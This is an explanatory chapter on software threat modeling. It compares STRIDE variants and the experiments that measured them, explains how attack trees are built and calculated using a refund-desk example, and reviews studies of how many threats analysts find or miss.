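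A tree contains only the attacks somebody has already written down, and it describes them in general terms. Shostack noted that tampering with a web request is very different from tampering with a call between two programs on the same computer, and that the two need different defences. Engineers therefore also need to research the particular technology, including the past failures of similar products. A team that relies on the questions alone could answer all of them and still miss a weakness peculiar to its own system.

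### Analysing similar elements once

Fifty-two pairs are manageable, but a diagram with 150 elements can easily produce more than 400. Reduction shortens the work by treating similar elements as one. Hernan and colleagues allow this when the elements use the same technology and are inside the same trust boundary.

At the refund desk, two flows run between the web front end and the ticket database over the same connection, so analysing them together leaves three fewer pairs to check and probably misses little. The ticket database and the audit log need separate analyses, even if they use the same technology, because a trust boundary separates them and only the log has to serve as evidence against a clerk.

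Two flows connect the refund service and the clerk, and both satisfy the rule for reduction. One carries the ticket to the clerk's screen, and the other carries the approval back. An attacker could alter the ticket to deceive the clerk into approving the wrong refund, or forge the approval and bypass the clerk. An analyst who merges the flows might record "tampering between service and clerk", think of only one of these attacks, and miss the other. Similar technology is therefore a weak reason to merge flows that do different jobs.

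Beginners sometimes misuse the shortcut. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) found in an experiment that teams using STRIDE-per-element each repeated a threat under another title about six times on average. The two most common causes of this repetition were misuse of reduction and what they called threat fabrication, in which students invented threats to fill every cell of the table.

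### Interactions instead of elements

Shostack's 2014 book *Threat Modeling* also describes STRIDE-per-interaction, in which the analyst considers each flow in the diagram together with the elements at its two ends. "The customer sends a refund request to the web front end" is one interaction, and the refund desk has nine. A longer chart lists the categories to consider for each kind of interaction. When an external entity sends input to a process, for example, the chart lists spoofing and repudiation. The analyst considers whether someone else could send the request in the customer's name, and whether the company could later deny having received it. STRIDE-per-element would list the second threat only as "web front end, repudiation", without mentioning the customer it would harm.

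Shostack presented the element version as simpler for beginners and warned that the interaction version was "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". He also claimed that the two lead to the same number of threats. Tuma and Scandariato tested this with 110 master's students in software engineering, who worked in 27 teams. Most of the students knew little about security. After four hours of training, the teams had four hours to draw and analyse a home monitoring system they knew from their course. The researchers then compared each team's report with a list of the threats that the researchers considered correct for that team's diagram.

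*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students. Nearly all of them worked in pairs, and they had about two hours. In the table, precision is the share of reported threats that were valid, and recall is the share of threats on the reference list that the team found.

| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
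|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

Of the three measures that Tuma and Scandariato set out to compare, only recall differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.028). The element teams had higher recall, mainly on denial of service, and they also found more correct tampering threats. The interaction chart may explain part of the difference, since only 3 of its 72 entries concern tampering and its complexity may have slowed the students. The interaction teams also drew slightly larger diagrams, with about 42 elements compared with 37, and larger diagrams contain more threats that a team can miss.

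In the replication, the interaction teams did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of their lead in correct threats per hour comes from one team, which reported 10 correct threats and 30 incorrect ones in under an hour. Without that team, the interaction average falls from 3.57 to about 2.8 per hour, close to the element teams' 2.5. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two methods were equivalent, allowing a difference of half a correct threat per hour or five percentage points of precision. The tests did not show equivalence, and Mbaka and Tuma concluded that the methods were not equivalent. With only 22 teams, it is safer to leave the question open. The replication also did not measure recall, so it could not check the main finding of 2018.

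Both experiments counted a threat as incorrect if the team put it in the wrong STRIDE category. This makes marking more consistent, but it penalises teams that apply the categories loosely, as Hernan and colleagues recommended. Some of the threats marked incorrect could have been useful to a developer. Students in both experiments found the methods tedious.

A team of beginners therefore has a modest reason to start with STRIDE-per-element. Neither experiment tested experts, whom STRIDE-per-interaction supposedly suits better.

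Another drawback of working through every element is that trivial and serious threats get the same attention. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that adds an analysis of the assets and then follows scenarios through the diagram. According to Tuma's preprint, the study had 15 participants from two automotive organisations, with one team per method in each organisation. The two methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE participants found twice as many high-priority ones. Four teams are too few to establish how large the advantage is, but the result suggests that a team short of time should decide what is worth protecting before it examines every arrow.

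### Ranking and fixing the threats

A STRIDE category helps suggest a fix because it identifies the property that needs protection. If the threat is spoofing, for example, the team looks for better authentication. Shostack thought this mattered psychologically too, since many engineers are frustrated when they are told about a problem but not how to fix it. Microsoft also encouraged teams to record threats as bugs and mitigations as features, which developers already knew how to handle.

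Microsoft's guidance gave four ways to address a threat, in order of preference:

1. Redesign the system to remove it.
2. Apply a standard mitigation, such as an access control list.
3. Invent a new mitigation, with caution.
4. Accept the risk, if company policy allows it.

New mitigations rank low because, in Shostack's experience, naive approaches to security rarely work. In his slides, he advises engineers to find out what similar products have done and how well it worked.

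The altered ticket shows why redesign comes first. The message authentication code, a standard mitigation, left the team with a secret key to protect. The refund service could instead look up the purchase price in the company's sales records and ignore the amount on the ticket, so the insider would gain nothing by changing it. But the redesign would add a data store and a flow to the diagram, giving the team six new pairs to go through, for a total of 58.

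Teams that don't have time to address every threat also need a way to rank them. In 2002, the second edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* added a scoring method called DREAD. The letters stand for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The analyst scores each threat on all five, typically from 1 to 10, and averages the scores.

Shostack objected that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which can make a risk assessment look algorithmic when it isn't. Two analysts scoring the replayed payment instruction might agree about how the attack works and about everything else except the damage. If one imagines a single refund paid twice and gives the damage a 2, while the other imagines a program that repeats every refund for a month and gives it a 9, their averages differ by 1.4 points, which could easily reorder the list. The average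 also hides the individual scores, so a devastating attack that is hard to discover can score the same as a nuisance that anyone could find. Shostack allowed that DREAD might work for some systems, but he gave it as an example of a step that people add to threat modeling because it seems obviously necessary, without understanding its drawbacks or benefits.

### Checking the finished model

The last of Microsoft's four steps is validation. Shostack's paper and slides list these checks:

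- Does the diagram match the final code?
- Has the team listed the STRIDE threats for each element, or at least for those that touch a trust boundary?
- Has somebody reviewed the whole model, including the test team?
- Has the team mitigated every threat, and done so correctly?

He observed that testers often find problems with a threat model because they approach it differently. Individuals also had to sign off that the model included all the trust boundaries and accurately described what the team was building.

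These checks can catch a skipped element or a forgotten mitigation. They are much less useful for finding a threat that nobody thought of, since a team can write something beside all 52 pairs and still miss the replayed payment. Protecting each part also doesn't prove that the whole system is secure. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet show that components individually immune to spoofing remain immune when combined.

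### Threats outside the six

A clerk's approval of a refund for a friend is hard to classify under STRIDE. The clerk signs in under their own name, so there is no spoofing. Approving refunds is the clerk's job, so there is no elevation of privilege. Repudiation doesn't apply unless the clerk denies the approval. The payment instruction reaches the provider as the refund service sent it, so there is no tampering.

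Kohnfelder and Garg knew about threats like this in 1999. After the six categories, they listed several others that software alone could not completely address, under the heading "Beyond the basic threats". One was privilege misuse, in which someone with administrative access breaks security procedures, for instance by visiting an untrusted website. Another was the rogue administrator, against whom they thought Microsoft's products could do very little. A third was abuse of trust, in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, intentionally or not, for example by sending the user's profile back to the vendor without asking. They also included physical security, which most software assumes.

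They still wanted each product team to consider these threats during its security review, state which ones it had not addressed, and explain why. An analyst who works only from the later element table has no such reminder. Hernan and colleagues did point out, under tampering, that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access to a database, so an analyst who thinks about insiders can use the categories to find some of these threats. For the refund desk, the best defences against a dishonest clerk are mostly procedures, such as requiring a second clerk for large refunds and having a manager review a sample of the rest.

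The table has an empty cell where abuse of trust would go. The payment provider receives customers' details and could sell them, but the table assigns only spoofing and repudiation to external entities. Shostack noticed this gap and suggested that "information disclosure by external entity" would describe some privacy problems well. With that addition, the refund desk's analyst would have to consider what the provider, the clerk and the customer might each reveal.

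The categories also cover little of what happens outside the computer. STRIDE has no category for physical harm, such as the injury a configuration error in a medical device could cause a patient. The textbook chapter that gives this example half-seriously proposes adding a final D, for "damage" or "danger", to make STRIDED.

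## Building an attack tree and calculating with it

A clerk who approves a refund for a friend is hard to place in STRIDE but fits easily into an attack tree. The goal at the top of the refund desk's tree is to get a refund the company doesn't owe.

### From a goal to a tree

In Schneier's procedure, the analyst chooses an attacker's goal, which becomes the root of the tree, and lists the ways to achieve it. Each way becomes a smaller goal with its own list, and the analyst continues down to the leaves, which need no further breakdown. Someone else then looks for missing attacks and adds them, and this review may go on for several months. Each root goal gets its own tree, though trees can share parts. When the tree is ready, the analyst assigns values to the leaves and uses them to answer questions about the system.

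His first example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which works only if the attacker listens to a conversation and the owner says the combination during it. AND joins steps that must all succeed, like these two, and OR joins alternatives, such as picking the lock and cutting the safe open.

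Schneier offers little to someone who can't think of any attacks, beyond saying that practice helps. Shostack devoted a chapter of his 2014 book to the problem. In his view, the earlier procedure by Salter and colleagues helped security experts but didn't explain how to generate the branches. He suggests some standard ways to divide the first level. For example, attacks on a system can be divided into physical access, subverting software and subverting a person, while attacks on a product can be grouped by the stages of its life, from design to disposal. The analyst then looks for another way each node could happen, perhaps using STRIDE as a prompt.

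The refund desk's tree has three branches. The costs are estimates of what an attacker would spend, and the last column shows the same tree after the company starts checking receipts against its purchase records.

| Node | Type | Cost at first | Cost with receipt check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receive a refund that is not owed** | OR | **$250** | **$2,500** |
| A. Act as the clerk | AND | $2,500 | $2,500 |
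| A1. Steal the clerk's password | Leaf | $500 | $500 |
| A2. Obtain the clerk's second factor | Leaf | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| B. Bribe the clerk | Leaf | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| C. Deceive the clerk | AND | $250 | $3,200 |
| C1. Forge a receipt | Leaf | $50 | $3,000 |
| C2. Make repeated claims | Leaf | $200 | $200 |

The second factor is the small hardware key that the team added after its STRIDE analysis. Repeated claims are necessary because a clerk may turn down the first few.

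This tree has nothing under subverting software, which is one of Shostack's first-level headings. The STRIDE analysis had already produced three candidates: an insider who edits a stored ticket, a replayed payment instruction, and hostile text that the refund service executes. The example omits them to keep the arithmetic short, but a real analyst would add them. Adding a branch under OR can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it. So if the leaf estimates are right, a sensible attacker would need to spend at most $250, and an attack that nobody listed may be cheaper.

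STRIDE can also provide the structure of the tree. *strideSEA* (2025) describes a security evaluation that identified 31 threats. A separate branch for each would have made the tree too complex, so the first level uses the STRIDE categories. The analyst can then work on one small group at a time, such as the five tampering threats.

Sometimes a suitable tree already exists. Shostack reprints one from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that covers fraud by insiders and has an entry for false refunds. It is based on experience of finding and exposing fraud, so an analyst who uses it draws on past cases as well as the system's design. If someone has written a formal model of the system, software can generate a tree from it.

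Shostack warns that trees written as outlines can be ambiguous. In one of his examples, "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" appear under "attack voting equipment", and the reader cannot tell whether the attacker needs both or just one. If branch A of the refund tree had the same ambiguity, a reader who took its two leaves as alternatives would think that acting as the clerk costs the attacker only $500, when it costs $2,500. Shostack also advises marking attacks that the system already prevents instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that someone considered them.

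### Finding the cheapest attack

To calculate costs, the analyst works up from the leaves. An AND node costs the sum of its children, since the attacker must pay for every step, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. At first, acting as the clerk costs $2,500, bribing the clerk $4,000 and deceiving the clerk $250, so deception is the cheapest attack.

With the receipt check in place, a forged receipt is useless unless a matching purchase exists. This raises the cost of the forgery to $3,000 and of branch C to $3,200, so acting as the clerk becomes the cheapest attack at $2,500. The check made deception $2,950 more expensive, but the cost of the cheapest attack rose by only $2,250 because the attacker can switch branches. To raise it further, the company would have to make it harder to act as the clerk, since making receipts harder to forge would no longer affect the cheapest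 attack. Even then, the cheapest attack could not cost more than $3,200 unless the company also strengthened another branch.

Schneier makes the same point with his safe. Among the attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. The owner could pay that person more, which Schneier supposes would raise the bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably for thugs to threaten the person. The higher pay adds $60,000 to the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack. It also puts the employee at greater risk of violence, which a tree that records only costs would not show.

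Leaves can have values other than costs. Schneier also marks each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In his example, the possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner. The analyst can also combine values to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, the cheapest legal attack, or the best attack for someone with little skill.

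The attackers determine which of these searches matters. At the refund desk, a warehouse worker who has already watched a clerk type the password saves $500, so branch A costs him $2,000. A customer in another city may be limited to branch C.

The analyst also has to compare an attack's cost with its reward. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more. This comparison is harder at the refund desk because the root of the tree doesn't specify an amount. Nobody would spend $250 for a single $40 refund, but an attacker who can act as the clerk may be able to approve dozens of refunds before anyone notices. A more useful root would state how much money the attacker wants.

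In Schneier's larger example, the attacker's goal is to read a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. Users at the time worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. His tree included many attacks that avoid the encryption, such as recording the passphrase as the user types it, capturing the screen when the user reads the message, or guessing a weak passphrase. He concluded that the choice of algorithm and key length was probably the least important influence on PGP's overall security. He compared using longer keys to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping that the enemy runs into it. His article does not give the cost of each attack, but the conclusion needs only a rough ranking by difficulty, since installing a program to record keystrokes was plainly easier than breaking the encryption.

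### Two rules for probability

There is one natural rule for combining costs at an OR node, because an attacker who needs only one branch will pay for only one. There are at least two natural rules for combining probabilities. Suppose branches A, B and C have success probabilities of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20.

An attacker who chooses the best branch and tries nothing else succeeds with probability 0.20, the largest of the three. One who tries all three fails only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

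1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.2628, or about 0.26.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, which is often doubtful. A clerk who catches a forged receipt may be harder to bribe the next day, and the formula would then overestimate how much it helps to try every attack.

Both rules assume that the attacker decides what to try. Horne, Mauw and Tiu argue in *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative* that the environment or an active defender decides at some points in the tree. Suppose deception works with probability 0.35 on a careless clerk and 0.05 on a careful one, and each works half the shifts. An attacker who knows the rota can choose the careless clerk and succeed with probability 0.35. Without the rota, the chance is the average, 0.20. If the company spots suspicious claims and sends them all to the careful clerk, the chance falls to 0.05. The analyst therefore needs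 to record who or what makes the choice.

Attackers who care about money also weigh the chance of success against the cost. If a false refund brings in $2,000 and the company doesn't check receipts, branch C has an expected gain of 0.20 × $2,000 − $250 = $150. Paying for all three branches in advance would cost $6,750 and return about $526 on average. A rational attacker would try deception alone, even though trying all three gives the best chance of success.

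Jürgenson and Willemson worked out rules for calculating the attacker's exact expected outcome when leaves have several values like these, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of leaves. A computer can check all 32 combinations of the refund tree's five leaves, but a tree with 50 leaves has more than a million billion.

### What a tree stands for

Two analysts can draw the same attacks in different ways. One might put "deceive the clerk" at the top level, while another puts it under a new node called "use the clerk". Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), gave trees a formal meaning that ignores such differences. A tree stands for an "attack suite", the set of attacks it allows, and each attack is a collection of leaves. The refund tree stands for

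{ {password, second factor}, {bribe}, {forged receipt, repeated claims} }.

Two trees are equivalent if they have the same attack suite. Mauw and Oostdijk also gave two rules for rewriting a tree without changing its meaning. An AND inside another AND can merge with it, and an AND with a choice inside it can become a choice between two ANDs. For example, "steal the key, and guess or phish the password" becomes "steal the key and guess the password, or steal the key and phish the password". Repeating these steps in any order always ends with the same flat list of attacks.

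This definition makes it possible to check when working up from the leaves is correct. The calculation has to give the same answer as valuing each attack on the flat list and then combining the results. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that it does if the order and grouping of the children don't matter and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For costs, this means

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z),

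which is true for any three numbers. Paying x and then choosing the cheaper of y and z costs the same as choosing the cheaper of the two complete attacks.

The cost of defending against all the attacks is a sensible value to calculate, but it fails this test. The rules are reversed, because the company must block every child of an OR but only the cheapest child of an AND. Suppose it costs $600 to protect the hardware key, $300 to prevent password guessing and $400 to prevent phishing. In the tree that joins key theft by AND to a choice between guessing and phishing, the calculation gives $600, the smaller of $600 and $300 + $400 = $700. On the flat list, it blocks each attack separately and gives $300 + $400 = $700. The $600 is the better answer, since protecting the key stops both attacks. But the result depends on how someone drew the tree, so Mauw and Oostdijk exclude this kind of value.

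Searches can fail in a similar way. Schneier finds all attacks within a budget by deleting every node that costs more than the budget, which works because no step can cost more than the whole attack. A search for attacks that cost exactly $2,500 would fail if it deleted every node with a different cost. It would remove the password at $500 and the second factor at $2,000, which together make up a $2,500 attack.

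The definition also leaves out the order of the steps. Order doesn't affect the cost of an attack, but it can affect how long the attack takes. Two steps that can be done at the same time take as long as the slower one, while steps that must follow one another take the sum of their times. Later versions of attack trees therefore include a sequential AND, whose children must succeed from left to right. It would suit an attack that involves forging a receipt and then making repeated claims.

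### When two branches need the same step

Suppose an analyst describes branch A in more detail. To approve a false refund, the attacker must read the ticket AND submit the approval. Reading the ticket requires the clerk's password, which costs $500. Submitting the approval requires the password and the second factor, which cost $500 and $2,000. The two steps add up to $3,000, but the attacker has to steal the password only once, so the true cost is $2,500.

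The error could change which attack looks cheapest. If forging a receipt cost $2,600, branch C would come to $2,800 and appear cheaper than branch A at $3,000. The company would then concentrate on receipts, although acting as the clerk would actually be cheaper.

Mauw and Oostdijk's formal meaning doesn't correct this mistake, because each attack in their system is a multiset, a collection in which an item can appear more than once. The password appears twice, so the attack costs $3,000. Counting an item twice is right when the attacker must repeat a step, such as bribing the same clerk on two occasions. Mauw and Oostdijk point out that ordinary sets would also work if combining a value with itself left it unchanged. Addition doesn't meet this condition, since 500 + 500 is 1,000.

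*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) treats an attack as an ordinary set of steps, so each step counts once. The simple calculation still works for some values, such as the skill an attack requires, but costs need another method. The skill required is that of the hardest step, which is the same however often that step appears.

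Removing duplicates after the usual calculation isn't enough, because the calculation may already have rejected the cheapest attack. Suppose the company requires both a clerk and a manager to approve large refunds. An attacker can bribe each of them for $4,000, or pay $5,000 to an administrator who can enter both approvals. Working up the tree, the calculation compares the administrator with the clerk for one approval and with the manager for the other. The $4,000 bribe is cheaper each time, so the total is $8,000. This attack has no duplicates to remove, but bribing the administrator would cost only $5,000.

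Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a smaller example with the same structure and solve the problem with a binary decision diagram. The diagram puts the leaves in a fixed order and branches at each one on whether the attacker carries out that step. Each path ends in success or failure, and the diagram merges points whose remaining possibilities are identical.

If the diagram's order is administrator, clerk, manager, bribing the administrator leads straight to success. Otherwise the attacker must bribe both the clerk and the manager, and skipping either leads to failure. The calculation starts at the end of the diagram, where the remaining cost is zero for success and infinite for failure, and works backwards. At each step, it compares the cost of continuing without the step to the step's price plus the cost of continuing after it, and keeps the smaller.

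1. At the manager, the attacker can fail or pay $4,000 and succeed. The cost is $4,000.
2. At the clerk, the attacker can fail or pay $4,000 and go on to the manager. The cost is $8,000.
3. At the administrator, the attacker can go on without this bribe, for $8,000, or pay $5,000 and succeed. The cost is $5,000.

No path contains the same leaf twice, so the attacker never pays for a step twice.

The calculation visits each point in the diagram once, so it is fast if the diagram is small. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The order of the leaves can greatly affect its size, and finding the best order is a hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report, however, that the diagrams are usually compact in practice.

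No method is likely to be fast for every tree. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, proves that the problem is NP-hard when branches share steps. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Suppose the bribery example had 40 approvals, each of which several insiders could enter. The attacker would have to find the cheapest group of insiders who could enter all 40 between them. Choosing the cheapest insider for each approval may miss that group, and the number of possible groups is enormous. The 2022 paper leaves open how to calculate efficiently for trees that have both shared steps and sequential ANDs.

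Shared steps also limit Schneier's plan for reusing trees. He suggests that an analyst whose system includes PGP can insert the finished PGP tree and needs to know only the value at its root. This is safe if the PGP tree connects to the rest of the larger tree only through that root, which is the condition Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give for analysing part of a tree separately. A keystroke logger could break the condition, because it might capture both the PGP passphrase and the computer's password. The analyst then also needs the details of the PGP tree.

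### Adding the defences

An ordinary attack tree shows the receipt check only as a change in a number. *Foundations of attack-defense trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, adds nodes for the defender's actions. A defence can appear under the attack it blocks, and an attack on that defence can appear under the defence.

At the refund desk, "check receipts against purchases" would go under "forge a receipt", and "create a matching purchase record" would go under the check. The attacker now has to pay for both the $50 forgery and the false purchase record. If the record costs $2,950, the total is the $3,000 in the table. Similarly, before the company introduced the hardware key, a stolen password alone was enough for branch A, so the branch would have cost $500. An attack-defence tree shows that the key blocks the use of a stolen password and that stealing the key overcomes this defence.

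The disadvantage is a larger drawing. Shostack mentions an earlier suggestion to mark mitigations on a tree with circles, but warns that doing so may make the tree too complex. His rule of thumb is to fit each tree or subtree on one page.

Researchers described attack-defence trees as easy for beginners before anyone had tested this with users. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes that few studies have examined whether people accept the notation. It cites recent experiments by Broccia and colleagues in which people with a technical background understood the trees well and accepted them, and concludes that even a limited technical background is enough. These findings about understanding and acceptance don't establish that adding defences to a tree helps anyone choose better defences.

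### Where the numbers come from

Mauw and Oostdijk observe that once someone has chosen what to measure, the rules for combining values usually follow from that choice. The analyst's judgement goes into setting the values of the leaves. Schneier expected analysts to research every value and repeat the work as attacks become easier and better information becomes available. He said his own figures were only illustrations.

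A tester can time how long it takes to forge a convincing receipt, and the company can run a trial to see how many false claims its clerks approve. The cost of bribing a particular clerk is harder to find, because nobody can look it up and the clerk probably wouldn't answer honestly if asked. The choice of branches also depends on the analyst. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, reports that building a tree relies heavily on personal experience, so trees by different people vary significantly.

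The analyst can at least check whether plausible errors would change the decision, for example by assuming that the true cost of every leaf is between half and double the estimate.

| Branch | Range before the receipt check | Range after the receipt check |
|---|---|---|
| A. Act as the clerk | $1,250 to $5,000 | $1,250 to $5,000 |
| B. Bribe the clerk | $2,000 to $8,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 |
| C. Deceive the clerk | $125 to $500 | $1,600 to $6,400 |

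Before the receipt check is introduced, deception is the cheapest attack whatever the exact figures. If the other estimates are right, forging a receipt would have to cost more than $2,300, or 46 times the estimate, before acting as the clerk became cheaper. The company can therefore introduce the check without settling whether a forgery costs $50 or $100.

After the check, the ranges overlap, and any of the three branches could be the cheapest. If forging a receipt costs less than $2,300 instead of the estimated $3,000, deception is still the cheapest attack. An error of less than 25% in that estimate would be enough to misdirect the company's next investment. The company would do better to research the forgery and the hardware key further, or to treat the three branches as roughly equal, than to rely on the $700 difference between A and C.

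This will often happen when the method is used well. The first defences deal with the attacks that are obviously cheap. The remaining attacks have similar costs, so deciding which to defend against next requires more accurate estimates.

### Comparisons with misuse cases

Researchers have compared attack trees with misuse cases, another way of drawing threats. A use case is a task someone carries out with a system, such as a customer requesting a refund. A misuse case is something a hostile person tries to do with the system, such as requesting a refund with a forged receipt. The diagram shows the hostile actions beside the legitimate ones they threaten.

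Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre (2009) ran two experiments, with 28 and 35 students. Each student worked alone on two tasks, using attack trees for one and misuse cases for the other. They found more threats with attack trees, particularly when they were not given a use-case diagram to start from. But their opinions of the two techniques were similar, and liking a technique didn't predict doing well with it.

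Karpati and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats. Misuse cases tended to produce threats from earlier stages of development, which the student experiments had not shown. According to Mbaka and Tuma's registered report, which reviews both studies, the advantage of attack trees was not statistically significant in one of them, apparently the one with practitioners. The industrial result is therefore weaker evidence for attack trees than it first appears.

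Mbaka and Tuma also describe a smaller comparison that applied attack trees, misuse cases and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, to wireless hotspots. Misuse cases were easier to learn, but their output was hard to read.

A longer list may contain trivial or unrealistic threats, so the number of threats is a limited measure of success. The experiments did not include STRIDE, so they give little guidance to a team choosing between it and attack trees. They do give some reason to use attack trees over misuse cases when the aim is to find as many threats as possible. A team can also use both, as *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* proposes, with misuse cases for an overview and an attack tree for the details of each threat.

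## How many threats people find and how many they miss

The experiments with attack trees and misuse cases counted the threats that people found. To count the threats they missed, a researcher has to know what a complete analysis would contain, and "complete" can mean at least four things:

- The analyst considered every box in the procedure. For the refund desk, this means all 52 pairs of elements and STRIDE categories.
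- The analyst found every item on a checklist that applies to the system, such as the leaves of the twelve threat trees.
- The analyst found every threat that a panel of experts listed for the same system.
- The analyst found everything that could happen to the system.

A researcher can compare an analysis with the boxes, the checklist or the experts' list, because all three are recorded. But researchers can't measure how much of everything that could happen an analyst found, because nobody has a complete list of it.

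A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which reference list the researchers used, because an analysis can be complete by one measure but not by another. A team can fill in all 52 pairs and still miss an item on the checklist, such as the replayed payment. A team that finds every applicable leaf may still miss the clerk who approves a refund for a friend. A panel of experts might list that threat, especially if one of them has worked in a shop.

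### Ten teams of students

The most detailed count is in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science used STRIDE to analyse a system for producing and selling digital newspaper editions. The main study covers the first two years, with 41 students in 10 teams.

The students had three lectures of two and a half hours, a supervised session of four hours and about ten days to finish the work at home. About half of their course grade depended on the projects. Each team applied STRIDE-per-element and the twelve threat trees to the whole system or a part of it. The system had no authentication, logging or encryption. The average diagram had 14 elements, slightly fewer than the refund desk's 16.

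Two of the researchers decided which leaves of the threat trees applied to the system, then marked the reports independently. They disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 reported threats and settled those cases by discussion. To count as valid, a threat had to match a leaf clearly, fit the security assumptions and be realistic. A threat counted as overlooked if its leaf applied to the system but the team's report gave no example of it.

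| Team | Elements in diagram | Valid | Invalid | Overlooked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 3 | 44 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 47 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4 | 45 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 45 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 23 | 13 | 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
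| 9 | 7 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| **Mean** | **14.3** | **21.1** | **4.9** | **38.7** | **0.81** | **0.36** |

About four in five of the reported threats were valid, but teams found on average only 36% of the threats on the reference list. Two unusually successful teams raised that average, and the median was 26%.

Team 9 missed only 2 leaves, but it also reported 15 invalid threats, the most of any team. It may have written down nearly everything the trees suggested. That would be reasonable if a security expert could check the list afterwards, and the team's precision was only slightly below average. It also had the smallest diagram and five members, which may have left more time for each leaf. But a small diagram did not ensure a good result, since team 10's had only three more elements and that team found 8 threats.

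Teams that spent more time did not find more valid threats. On average, the teams spent 25 person-hours on the task, about half of it finding threats and half writing them up. They found 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour with the writing included. These results give no evidence that doubling the hours would reduce the number of threats missed. They also can't prove that extra time is useless, since there were only ten teams and they recorded their own hours.

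The results also varied by category. For denial of service, the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. About half the repudiation threats they reported were invalid, often because the students described the attack too vaguely for anyone to judge it.

The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated drawing the diagram and matching the categories as easy, and finding and documenting the threats as of normal difficulty. The researchers got the same impression of overconfidence when they discussed the results with the students at the final exams. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them (correlation 0.81), perhaps because they had a better idea of the size of the task.

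In the third year, 16 students in four teams added authentication and authorisation to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were much larger, with about 47 elements, and they spent almost three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, close to the earlier results, but the rate fell to 0.5 valid threats an hour. These figures are rough, because there were only four teams and one researcher marked the reports, but they suggest that low recall is not limited to systems without any security.

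The third year also showed how an incomplete analysis can be useful. Before using STRIDE, the teams were explicitly asked to write security requirements for authentication and authorisation, but all of them assumed that some form of authentication already existed. Afterwards, they called for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of credentials and sessions that expire, and they considered how customers could tell the real site from a fake one. No comparison group reconsidered its requirements without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from simply looking again.

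### How the reference list affects the score

Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against the catalogue of threat trees. A team received credit for a leaf after giving one example, so a team that noticed eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to list it for the others. This was fair, because the course had taught the students to use reduction. If the study had counted every applicable threat at every element, the reference list would have averaged 214 threats per diagram instead of about 60, and 21.1 valid threats would have meant a recall of about 10%.

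Every leaf also counts equally, so a team that misses a way for outsiders to read the whole subscriber database loses as much as one that misses a minor nuisance. A manager therefore cannot learn from the study whether the overlooked threats were the dangerous ones.

The rules also penalise a team for reporting realistic threats outside the catalogue, because a threat had to match a leaf to count as valid. At the refund desk, a team that reported the clerk's favour to a friend would probably lose precision and gain no recall. The study does not report how often this happened.

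These choices make it hard to compare studies. Tuma and Scandariato later measured a recall of 0.62 for STRIDE-per-element, well above 0.36, but their reference list contained the threats they considered correct for each team's own diagram. The difference in recall may come from the lists as much as from the students. Researchers made both lists by reading a design. Applications with known vulnerabilities offer a more independent standard, which researchers have used mainly to test software.

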